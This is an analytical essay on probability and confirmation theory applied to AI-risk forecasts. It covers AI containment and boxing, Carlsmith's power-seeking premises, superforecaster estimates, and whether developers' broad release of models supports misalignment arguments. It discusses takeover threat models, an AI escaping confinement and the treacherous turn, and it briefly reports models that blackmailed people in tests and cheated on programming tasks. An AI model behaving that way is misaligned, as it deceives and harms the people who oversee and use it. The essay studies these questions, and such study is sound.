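AI developers had sometimes limited or delayed releases. OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it worried about misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Google demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, Google's executives told staff that a company of its size risked its reputation by moving too fast. Google opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

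These two episodes count against the view that AI companies always release whatever they can, but they are also poor examples of containment. OpenAI delayed for only nine months, and Google relaxed its caution less than four months after a competitor's success. LaMDA also had access to the live internet at a time when most people could not use it, which shows that a company can be careful about who uses its model without being careful about what the model can access.

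### The choice of comparison

These histories give very different base rates. If AI is like ordinary software, we should expect developers to connect it, since that is how companies make software useful. We should expect more delay, more rules and some containment if it is more like technologies that their own makers call dangerous. Both comparisons are reasonable, and it was hard to know beforehand which would fit.

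Karnofsky thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. The critics also reason from existing software but reach the opposite expectation. The expectation depends on which feature of software one assumes AI will share. Google Maps supports Karnofsky in that it shows a route and leaves the driving to the user, but it also does this over the internet for anyone who asks, as the critics would expect.

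AI companies also belong to both classes. In June 2015, a few months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A forecaster in 2005 might reasonably have thought that people who believed AI would probably end the world would not start companies to build it, since the biologists at Asilomar had stopped work over fears of a much smaller disaster.

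The estimate also depends on how the outcome is defined. The software comparison makes it very likely that developers would put a weak AI online, but it is weaker evidence that they would continue to give access to a system after their own tests had found it dangerous. A forecast that developers would *ever* release without adequate safeguards is also much more likely to come true than a forecast that they would do so within a year of noticing a problem, because a longer period gives a moratorium more chances to fail.

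### Why it looks obvious now

People who know how something turned out are bad at judging how likely it looked before, a tendency called hindsight bias. This may be why most people who hear the old forecasts today find them unremarkable and think it was obvious that companies would connect AI to the internet.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. In the first experiment, students read a short account of a historical episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with the ending left out. They then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one. Twenty students were not told the outcome. Four other groups of twenty were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and had to judge from the account how likely it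 had been.

After reading the same few paragraphs, students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The British did win, but false endings also raised the estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, against 21.3% in the group told nothing. For the peace settlement, the figure rose from 12.3% to 27%.

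Fischhoff then asked some people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and others to estimate what students who did not know it would say. Both groups still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. They were largely unaware that the information had influenced them, so telling them to ignore it did little good.

In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their estimates. When people thought something had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. People's memories of their own forecasts are therefore not much more reliable than judgments made after the fact.

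Hindsight bias is a reason to doubt the critic who feels in 2026 that broad access was always inevitable. In Fischhoff's experiment, people who knew the outcome put its likelihood at 57%, while those who didn't put it at 34%. A confident 95% today may also be too high, though there's no formula for correcting it. The bias also affects defenders, who remember having predicted the outcome and may remember their opponents as more united and more foolish than they were.

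Some participants have noticed that hindsight may affect their own judgment. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post written after ChatGPT, complained that nobody had highlighted a future of gradual commercial release. Its author felt that this future should have been foreseeable, but added that the feeling might be hindsight bias. A commenter replied with two earlier discussions of the scenario, Kaj Sotala's 2015 survey and a chapter he published in 2018. The chapter had a diagram in which escaping from a box was only one way for an AI to get out, and did not matter if its owners released it. The commenter also distinctly remembered asking, in an old comment, why anyone bothered with arguments about boxes when money would make release inevitable, but that comment could not be found on any of the three sites where it might have been.

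The book chapter and the lost comment make the same point, but only the chapter is evidence of what somebody expected in 2018. Dated texts can still mislead, because people look for old predictions after they come true and overlook the ones that failed. But an author can't revise a printed sentence to fit later events the way people unknowingly revise their memories.

### What the sceptics wrote

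The defenders claim that their opponents used to say nobody would be so foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares recall this in If Anyone Builds It, calling the sceptics "Pollyannas" but naming none of them. The dated texts contain several different objections, only some of which would make the outcome surprising.

In 2001, Jimmy Wales described a scenario in which he would enter a room with an AI in a box. Yudkowsky had done his best to make the AI friendly, but nobody was sure whether it was. Wales would stay for thirty minutes, without a key, and threaten to empty his gun into its processor. In this message, which prompted Feynman's story about the satisfied visitors, Wales was considering whether people *could* keep an AI confined while talking to it. He assumed the box, as Atkins had in 1998 when he imagined a corporation sealing its AI off from the internet. Assuming confinement in a thought experiment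 is weak evidence of expecting developers to confine their AIs.

Karnofsky's critique is less useful here than it first appears, because he did not think that AI was safe in anyone's hands. He was an informed outsider who wrote at length, and he thought the Singularity Institute was neglecting the possibility that AI would remain a tool. But he also put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if a team activated an all-powerful AI whose goals it had carefully proved to be friendly. He objected that the institute's plan relied on getting a highly complex theory right without experiments.

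Karnofsky also considered the possibility that people would build agents to gain power and outrun other teams, because some people had already raised it with him. This shows that racing was a familiar argument by 2012. He answered that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure of it, so a programmer who did this would be "deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom" out of short-sighted greed. He did not rule out such a programmer, and concluded that the right precaution was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents, since someone that reckless would not use a theory of friendliness either.

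Karnofsky was even less inclined to expect that AI would be kept off the internet. His tool might have a safe set of simple actions for collecting data, such as using Google's API, which would put it online. He expected people to give it more autonomy as experiments showed that particular steps worked. This is close to what developers have done, or at least to what they would say they have done. It is therefore a mistake to cite him as a sceptic who ruled out broad access.

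*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 chapter by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, comes much closer to the remembered objection. In the chapter, which draws on his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker called scenarios in which an AI wrecks the world by pursuing a badly chosen goal "self-refuting". He wrote that they depended partly on the premise that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be "so idiotic" as to give it control of the universe without testing it.

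Pinker's evidence for expecting care was the culture of safety in rich countries. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accidents and changed the rules and the machines. He thought people who warned about AI wrote as if none of this had happened. When a writer named Torres attacked the book, Pinker (2019) made the same complaint in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, writing that people who spread fear of AI imagine "outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards" and then point out that safeguards are necessary.

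He is a prominent, informed person who did say that developers *would* be careful. It is less clear how wrong he was. He said that engineers would test AI before giving it control of the physical world, and developers do test their systems and have not given them that control. He did not promise that they would keep an AI off the internet. His accident figures also fit the critics' story better than he may have intended, because the improvement came after decades of what he called shocking rates of death and mutilation, as people learned from the accidents. If a technology in its early years follows the same pattern, carelessness will come first and safety later, which is little comfort if the first serious accident is too severe to recover from.

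Broad access refutes at most one of Pinker's arguments, because his other reasons for doubting the danger do not depend on developers being careful. He thought people confused intelligence with the wish to dominate, which evolution gave humans but a machine need not have. He also thought that understanding what somebody means by a request is part of intelligence, so a brilliant AI would not misread one disastrously. If he was right about either, a company's carelessness would matter much less.

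Other sceptics mostly disputed these other claims. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is an objection about timing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote in a public debate in 2019 that someone would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguards in them. This is the "nobody would be so foolish" objection, but it concerns what developers build into the machine and doesn't address what they connect it to.

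| Writer | Date | On containing AI | On whether developers would be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkins | 1998 | A sealed facility might be enough | Assumed that the company would build one |
| Wales | 2001 | A visitor could hold out against a boxed AI | Assumed the box |
| Karnofsky | 2012 | A tool would be safer than an agent and would not need a box | Expected tools by default, but allowed for reckless programmers |
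| LeCun | 2019 | Did not address it | Only a stupid designer would leave safeguards out of the AI's objectives |
| Pinker | 2019 | An AI could do nothing without human help | Yes, they would test first |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | 2025 | Many methods of control exist besides a box | Yes, for decisions with serious consequences |

The last of these is too late to show what people expected before developers connected their models, but it shows that some still expected care afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI would have to prove itself reliable in less critical settings long before anyone gave it consequential decisions, and they called this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. Their claim is a more precise version of Pinker's because they specify where the care will appear, so a chatbot with a web browser doesn't contradict it.

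### How common the objection was

A 2012 comment under Karnofsky's post directly supports the defenders' memory. The commenter complained that the proposal to build only tools came down to "just don't build that type of AI", and wrote that this was the same argument for keeping AI in a box, or not building it, "that most normal people make when they consider this issue". The outcome wasn't yet known, so the commenter had no successful forecast to take credit for. Yudkowsky's expectation in 2002 that people would keep proposing bigger boxes is similar evidence, since he presumably had real people in mind.

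Later recollections support the same conclusion. A commenter writing after GPT-3 observed that few people still suggested simply not letting AIs do things. Another remembers technological optimists being the first to propose keeping AI in a box. This second recollection has some value because the commenter blames the AI safety community for the failure to contain AI and has no wish to flatter the forecasters.

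All these witnesses took part in discussions of AI risk, however, and they were describing what other people had told them. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at the time about whether developers would contain an advanced AI. The remark about "most normal people" also combines two answers, that we could keep the AI in a box and that we could decline to build it, and neither is exactly a prediction about companies. People who say "just unplug it" in casual conversation may have given the question little thought. The objection was probably common in conversation but much less common among people who had studied the question. Pinker is the clearest example in print of someone in that second group who raised it.

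The commenter who blamed the safety community also suggested that Yudkowsky may have persuaded people that boxes don't work, so developers didn't bother with them, and nobody campaigned for containment because nobody worried about AI believed in it. Another participant recalls suggesting that researchers train an AI on data with no information about people or computers and study it in a sandbox. Worried colleagues replied that this would not hold a far superhuman AI, but some months later they thought the idea sounded quite reasonable compared with what the world was doing.

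If the forecasters helped to bring about what they forecast, they deserve less credit for foreseeing it. But their influence is unlikely to have been a large part of the cause. Microsoft and OpenAI had customers to win, and would have needed a strong reason to keep their products offline. The forecasters' failure to campaign for isolating AI systems may have removed one obstacle to what the companies already wanted to do.

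There is also reason to expect forecasters to predict too much carelessness. A reply to *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* described "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how much people will react to a danger once they see it. The post's author had made this mistake about Covid, predicting a bigger difference between countries with and without lockdowns than there was. People had read about crowded hospitals and stayed at home without being ordered to. A forecaster who always predicts that people will react too little will be right whenever they do.

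### Two estimates and what they do

The institutional claim can be read as a general one about how AI developers behave, including with more powerful future systems. Their record so far of racing and granting access is evidence for it. If the claim is true, that record was very likely, say 0.99. The disagreement is over how likely the same record would have been if the claim were false and developers generally restricted access to anything dangerous.

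Critics can say 0.95. Even a cautious company would put a weak and profitable AI online, as every other kind of software company had done. The likelihood ratio is then

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

Defenders can say 0.30. Informed people expected tests, tools and boxes, and biologists had shown that the makers of a frightening technology could restrain themselves. On that reading the ratio is

0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3

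Someone who started at 50% on the institutional claim would move to 51% using the critics' figures and to about 77% using the defenders'. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements, and none of the sceptics gave the figure of 0.30. Still, even the defenders' ratio is small compared with the ratio of 900 for the newcomer's snow forecast. To reach a ratio of 10, the defenders would have to show that the record had less than a 10% chance of occurring if developers were cautious, and the texts from 2012 alone make that hard to believe.

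A person who can't decide between the two readings should average the probabilities rather than the ratios. If the readings get equal weight, the probability of the record under caution is the average of 0.95 and 0.30, which is 0.625, and the ratio is about 1.6. Averaging the two ratios, 1.04 and 3.3, would give about 2.2, which overstates the evidence.

The critics' figure seems closer to the truth for access alone. Finney expected AI on the market in 2000, an administrator thought of agents as routine in 2012, and even Karnofsky, the supposed sceptic, described a safe tool that made calls to Google. The defenders' figure is more plausible for neglecting to contain a system that its own makers consider dangerous. Asilomar is the better comparison there, and Pinker thought people would have to be idiots to do it. But this part of the forecast, the most surprising, is also the least confirmed,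 and the 0.99 no longer fits it either. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities and shelved its successor, which one would not confidently expect from a thoroughly careless developer.

Both ratios apply only to the institutional claim. Neither 0.95 nor 0.30 is an estimate of how likely the companies' conduct was if advanced AI will not pursue unintended goals, so multiplying the odds of misalignment by the defenders' 3.3 would be a mistake even for a reader who accepts that ratio.

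## Working out which claims a confirmed forecast supports

The defenders argue that the danger requires both carelessness and misalignment, so evidence that developers are careless strengthens the case for danger even if it is not evidence about the goals of AI systems. This reasoning is sound, but people tend to draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody gives the institutional claim a probability of 0.8 and the misalignment claim a probability of 0.3, and treats the two as independent, so that learning whether one is true wouldn't change her view of the other. Anyone who thinks careless development produces misaligned systems would reject this assumption. If the claims are independent, multiplication gives the probability of each of the four combinations in which they could be true or false.

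| | Misaligned AI | No misaligned AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developers | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Careful developers | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

She then learns for certain that developers are careless. She drops the row for careful developers and divides the remaining row by 0.8 so that it adds up to 1. The probability that both claims are true rises from 0.24 to 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30. The probability of the misalignment claim, which was 0.30 across both rows, is still 0.30.

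Two claims together are never more probable than the less probable of them, so their joint probability can't exceed 0.30 until she learns something about the AI systems themselves. The developers' record also doesn't justify certainty about the institutional claim. The critics' likelihood ratio of 1.04 would raise that claim's probability from 0.80 to about 0.81, and the defenders' ratio of 3.3 would raise it to about 0.93. The probability of both claims together would then be about 0.24 for the critics, almost unchanged, and about 0.28 for the defenders.

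### Why a theory can gain when one of its parts does not

In the 1940s, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that any good account of evidence should meet the special consequence condition, under which evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. The main reason for wanting this condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), is that if observing white swans confirms that all swans are white, it should also confirm that the next swan will be white.

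If Hempel's condition held, the defenders would be right. "AI systems will be misaligned" follows from "developers will be careless and AI systems will be misaligned", so if confirmed carelessness is evidence for the longer claim, it would also have to be evidence for the shorter one.

But the condition fails if "confirms" means "raises the probability of", as Rudolf Carnap had shown by 1950. If you draw a card from an ordinary pack and learn that it is black, the probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If it is the ace of spades, it must be an ace. Yet the probability that it is an ace doesn't change (4 in 52 is the same as 2 in 26), because knowing a card's colour doesn't help you guess its rank.

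The condition probably appeals to people because it is true of a different kind of confirmation. Maher (2005) uses the term "absolute confirmation" for evidence that makes a hypothesis probable, rather than just more probable than before. If evidence makes it 90% likely that a card is the ace of spades, then it's at least 90% likely that the card is an ace. Similarly, anyone who now thinks that careless developers will probably build misaligned AI must think that misaligned AI is probable. But they may already have thought so for reasons unrelated to the developers.

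A related puzzle, which philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction, arises when a hypothesis includes an irrelevant claim. The newcomer to the desert town could have announced a single theory, that it would snow and that there was gold under the dunes. On a traditional view, a hypothesis gains support when we observe something it logically implies. Her theory implies snow, so the snow supports the whole theory, gold included. She could have attached any other claim to the snow forecast with the same result.

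Probability seems at first to avoid the problem. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) point out that evidence often raises the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of that hypothesis joined to something else. But the problem returns when the hypothesis implies the evidence. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and X for the irrelevant addition. If H guarantees E, then

P(H given E) = P(H) / P(E)

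and, because H and X together guarantee E as well,

P(H and X given E) = P(H and X) / P(E).

If E wasn't certain beforehand, P(E) is below 1, so dividing by it raises both probabilities. In the example about developers, P(E) is 0.8, so the probability of the institutional claim rises from 0.8 to 1 and the probability of the pair of claims rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

Philosophers have often replied that adding an irrelevant claim at least weakens the support. Here, the probability of the institutional claim rises by 0.20, while that of the pair rises by only 0.06. Patrick Maher, in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2004), objected that this depends on how one measures support. If we divide the new probability by the old one instead of subtracting, both claims rise by the same factor, 1.25. He also thought that showing the support to be weaker only softened the conflict with intuition,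 since the pair still counts as confirmed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theo Kuipers accepted that evidence for one part of a theory can confirm the whole theory, because the irrelevant part gets no confirmation on its own and we can still say exactly which part the evidence supports. By the same reasoning, a defender may say that developers' carelessness has confirmed "the AI risk argument", as long as the defender also says which part it confirmed.

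Ken Gemes and Gerhard Schurz wanted a stricter notion of confirmation. On Schurz's account, evidence genuinely confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of some part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. When it snows as the newcomer forecast, her theory becomes more probable only because it can no longer be wrong about the snow. Her claim about gold is no more probable than before.

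Both philosophers also had to restrict what counts as part of a hypothesis, because a hypothesis has too many logical consequences to count them all. For example, "AI systems will be misaligned" implies "developers will be careless or AI systems will be misaligned". That statement has a probability of 0.86 in the example, and it becomes certain once developers prove careless. If every consequence counted as a part, evidence of carelessness alone could then prove part of the misalignment claim. Gemes's notion of a content part rules this out. Very roughly, a consequence isn't a real part of a claim if the claim also implies something stronger that we can state in the same terms. The either-or statement fails this test because the misalignment claim also implies "AI systems will be misaligned", which is stronger and uses only terms already in the either-or statement.

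By Schurz's standard, the record so far may genuinely confirm that developers will be careless with later, more powerful systems, because that claim goes beyond what they have already done, but the record doesn't genuinely confirm that those systems will be misaligned.

The same reasoning applies when the evidence goes against the forecasters. In *Irrelevant Conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori (2010) extended the problem to hypotheses that the evidence counts against. Suppose OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra lowered somebody's probability for the institutional claim from 0.8 to 0.6. Their probability that both claims are true would fall from 0.24 to 0.18, but their probability for the misalignment claim would stay at 0.30. A critic who says that the company's restraint makes misaligned AI less likely is making the same mistake as the defenders, in the opposite direction.

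### Carlsmith's six premises

These writers' actual arguments are more complex than a two-part argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, so we can use it to see how confirming one premise affects a full argument.

His premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In somewhat simpler words than his, the premises are that by 2070:

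1. **Timelines:** it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives:** there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
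5. **Disempowerment:** this will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss will drastically and permanently reduce what human civilisation could have become.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. He said his estimates were unstable and that readers should hold them "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI systems might permanently disempower people even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for such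 cases.

Now suppose we become certain of the incentives premise. Replacing 0.80 with 1 gives

0.65 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.064

The total goes from about 5.1% to 6.4%. Carlsmith should be a little more worried, but most of his doubt was about something else.

The incentives premise isn't quite the same as the institutional claim, because a company could have strong incentives to build APS systems and still contain them well. Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in an unusual sense. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer one that didn't burn. His 20% doubt was mostly about whether the work we want from AI needs planning and strategic awareness, or whether collections of specialised systems could do it.

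Carelessness comes in later, because alignment difficulty depends partly on whether a dangerous system would still be attractive to deploy. Carlsmith thought decision-makers might misjudge how well they could control such a system, or might knowingly deploy it because competitors were doing the same. But he also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems beforehand, and the threat of regulation, lawsuits and public anger to make companies less willing to deploy a system they had doubts about. OpenAI did what he hoped for when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

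He put the probability of high-impact failures at 65%, partly because he expected the less responsible developers to start using dangerous systems and others to feel pressure to follow. He left the other 35% mostly because he expected warning shots (smaller accidents before a very large one), because the systems might be limited in what they could do, and because everyone has a strong interest in avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake. If developers ignored the warnings, high-impact failures would become more probable.

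It would be generous to treat the record of racing and broad access as proof of high-impact failures, since no AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage. Even so, if incentives and high-impact failures were both certain, the product would be

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or just under 10%. That is nearly double where Carlsmith started, so a defender can fairly say that facts about developers matter a good deal. The rest depends on how soon APS systems arrive, whether we can make them safe, whether their failures grow to involve all of humanity, and whether that would be a catastrophe.

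None of his premises states the misalignment claim on its own. Alignment difficulty compares how hard two kinds of system would be to build, while high-impact failures concerns systems already in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument and separates the claims more clearly. One claim is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and another is that some of these systems will seek power to achieve those goals. Neither claim mentions developers, so it's easier to see that a company's haste isn't direct evidence for or against either one.

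An appendix to Carlsmith's paper contains a small complication. He rewrote the argument with only three premises, leaving out incentives, and lowered alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. Since he thought strong incentives were 80% likely, those figures imply a probability for alignment difficulty if incentives were weak:

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x = 0.35, so x = 0.15

By his own numbers, learning that incentives are strong should raise the probability that alignment is difficult from 35% to 40%. The reason he gave is that without strong incentives, fewer dangerous systems would be attractive enough to deploy. He didn't suggest that a profitable system is more likely to have bad goals. The 6.4% already includes this increase, because the 40% assumes that incentives are strong.

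### How surprising the incentives were

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers to assess the argument and give their own probabilities. Eleven of the reviewers whose comments are public gave a separate probability for the incentives premise, ranging from 20% to 90%. The median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Someone who gave the premise 80% can raise their total probability by at most a quarter on learning that it is true.

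Two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave similar probabilities for incentives to build agents, 80% and 90%. But Garfinkel put alignment difficulty at 15%, while Kokotajlo put it at 75%, and their overall estimates of catastrophe were 0.4% and 65%. Because they already roughly agreed about incentives, they could watch companies rush to build agents for years without their overall estimates getting much closer.

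Strong incentives should have surprised the philosopher David Thorstad more than any other reviewer, since he gave them a probability of 20%. If he became certain of them and kept his other figures, his overall estimate would grow fivefold, from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to about one in a million. It would remain that low partly because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1%. A forecast can therefore be very surprising to someone and multiply their estimate by more than the defenders' ratio of 3.3, yet still leave that estimate very low.

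Twenty-one superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, answered the same questions in September 2022. Their estimates for incentives ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 85%. They then discussed the questions with each other and with others who joined them, and by May 2023 the group's median had risen to 90%.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
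|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' 1% is the median of their direct answers to the question about all six premises. Multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives about 0.2%. The two figures can differ because medians from a group don't have to multiply the way one person's probabilities do.

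The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every step up to alignment difficulty, but their estimate of catastrophe was much lower. They expected developers to have strong reasons to build these systems and, on balance, expected safe ones to be much harder to build. But they were more doubtful than Carlsmith that the resulting failures would be large or permanent. One superforecaster assigned 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty but 0.001% to high-impact failures, for a total of about one in 50 million. This person was certain of something close to the misalignment claim but almost certain that the catastrophe claim was false.

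Carlsmith didn't change his estimate much in response to the superforecasters. He had already raised it to above 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The incentives premise can't explain most of that rise, since giving that premise a probability of 100% would have raised his estimate only to 6.4%.

### Whether the danger always depended on carelessness

Calculations like these support the defenders' reply that the argument always depended on several claims all being true. But some of the most worried people deny that their argument has this structure.

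Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the probability that artificial general intelligence leads to ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that survival is a small target, and complained that people imagined ruin as one. He expects ruin unless humanity has all three of a strategy for deploying the first such AI that prevents others from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations whose internal workings let them deploy the AI safely.

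Suppose that each of the three has a 40% chance of going right, independently of the others. The probability of survival is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and the probability of ruin is 0.936. If the record of racing and broad access halves our confidence in the organisations, from 40% to 20%, survival falls to 0.032 and ruin rises to 0.968. Halving the chance of survival is a serious loss, but it adds only about three percentage points to a risk of ruin that was already very high.

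Soares was also one of Carlsmith's reviewers. He reached roughly 77% using three premises: one for timelines at 85%, one like alignment difficulty at 95%, and one for everything after that at 95%. His version has no separate incentives premise that events could confirm.

He and Kokotajlo both worried that Carlsmith's list of premises made catastrophe look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. They may also underestimate how much more likely the later steps would look if the earlier ones had come true. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems but answered that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it requires. The number of steps also affects how much a confirmed forecast seems to support the argument, since one success looks trivial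 among twenty steps but can look like half the case when there are only two.

An argument can also be conjunctive overall but disjunctive within one step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that AI able to do scientific and technical work could quickly outperform humans for any of several reasons, such as speed or mathematical ability, each of which might be enough alone. If one of these advantages turns out to be smaller than expected, the others may still be enough. But all of them support only the step about capability. The argument as a whole still depends on the misalignment claim, because an AI that outperformed us would not be a disaster if its goals matched ours.

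Containment can also fail in more than one way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail whether or not developers try it. They say in *If Anyone Builds It* that whatever a developer lets an AI do to make it useful, the AI can also do for its own purposes. This point is more general than the common interpretation of their view, which is that a clever AI could talk its way past any guard, though they believe that as well.

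The earlier example needs only one addition to represent this. Let f be the probability that containment would fail even if developers tried it. A misaligned AI gets free if developers are careless, or if they are careful and containment fails anyway:

0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × f)

If f is 0.9, this comes to 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294. Once we know that developers are careless, it rises to 0.30, so the confirmed forecast adds 0.006.

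| Chance that containment would fail anyway | Misaligned AI gets free, before | After learning that developers are careless | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

The more firmly someone believes that no containment would hold an AI system, the less a developer's failure to build any should worry them. A defender of the argument can't claim both that developers' carelessness has greatly strengthened it and that it never depended on their carelessness.

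News that developers are careless should greatly raise some people's estimates of the chance that a misaligned AI will get free. Someone might give the misalignment claim a probability of 0.9, but think there is only a 0.2 chance that developers will be careless and a 0.1 chance that containment would fail if they tried it. This person's initial estimate that a misaligned AI will get free is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.25. On learning that developers are careless, they should raise it to 0.9. Karnofsky held roughly this position in 2012, since he expected disaster from an all-powerful agent but thought that developers would build tools by default. The confirmed forecast is excellent evidence against that kind of reassurance, but it leaves the probability of the misalignment claim itself at 0.9.

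Whether "always conjunctive" is right therefore depends on which requirement one means. The argument has always required misaligned AI but, at least for Yudkowsky, it hasn't required careless developers since his 2002 role-playing game.

### What a harmless record would show

If developers give AI systems broad access, we can see what the systems do with it. A clean record from an AI with millions of users and internet access would be some evidence against misalignment, because the AI has had many chances to do harm. A sealed AI that nobody uses will have a clean record whatever its goals are.

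Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) used this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and developers keep giving the systems new tools. The three writers think the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems to plot to kill everyone, yet we rarely if ever catch one doing so.

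To see how much this could matter, start again with the misalignment claim at 0.3. Suppose that misaligned systems with broad access would have stayed harmless so far with probability 0.7, and that aligned systems would certainly have done so. The likelihood ratio of a harmless record is then 0.7, and the misalignment claim falls to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.21 / 0.91 ≈ 0.23

The pair of claims started with a probability of 0.24. The confirmed forecast that developers would be careless raised it to 0.30, and the harmless record would lower it to 0.23. The carelessness described in the defenders' best-confirmed forecast would therefore have created the conditions for evidence that more than cancels the support the forecast gave to the pair.

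The result is sensitive to the assumed 0.7 probability that misaligned systems would have stayed harmless. If that probability is 0.9 instead, the probability of the misalignment claim falls only to 0.28. The probability of the pair of claims also ends at 0.28, up from 0.24. Hempel's condition then fails in an extreme way, because the same news makes the whole theory more probable and one of its parts less probable. The pair becomes more probable whenever the probability of staying harmless is above about 0.74.

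Yudkowsky and Soares would put the figure close to 1, and if it is exactly 1, a harmless record is no evidence. As Barnett and colleagues quote them, language models are "noisy sources of evidence" because companies trained them to imitate people and to seem friendly. A model would therefore say it wants to help whatever its goals were. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it strikes, leads to the same figure.

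Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could explain away anybody's good behaviour like this. A colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take that possibility seriously without some specific sign of it. This is a fair reply to someone whose only reason for suspicion is that bad intent is possible. It is weaker against someone who has a separate argument that training produces unintended goals, because that argument doesn't depend on the behaviour we observe.

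There is a stricter limit on explaining good behaviour away. Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of bad behaviour, among them a model that blackmailed people in tests and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and they say that such cases are what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour is evidence for misalignment, then its absence has to be evidence against it. Suppose that misaligned systems stay harmless with probability 0.7 and aligned ones with probability 0.95, since even a well-meaning system can cause an accident. A harmful record would raise the misalignment claim from 0.30 to 0.72, and a harmless one would lower it to 0.24. A harmless record has a probability of 0.875 in this example and a harmful one 0.125, and

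0.875 × 0.24 + 0.125 × 0.72 = 0.30

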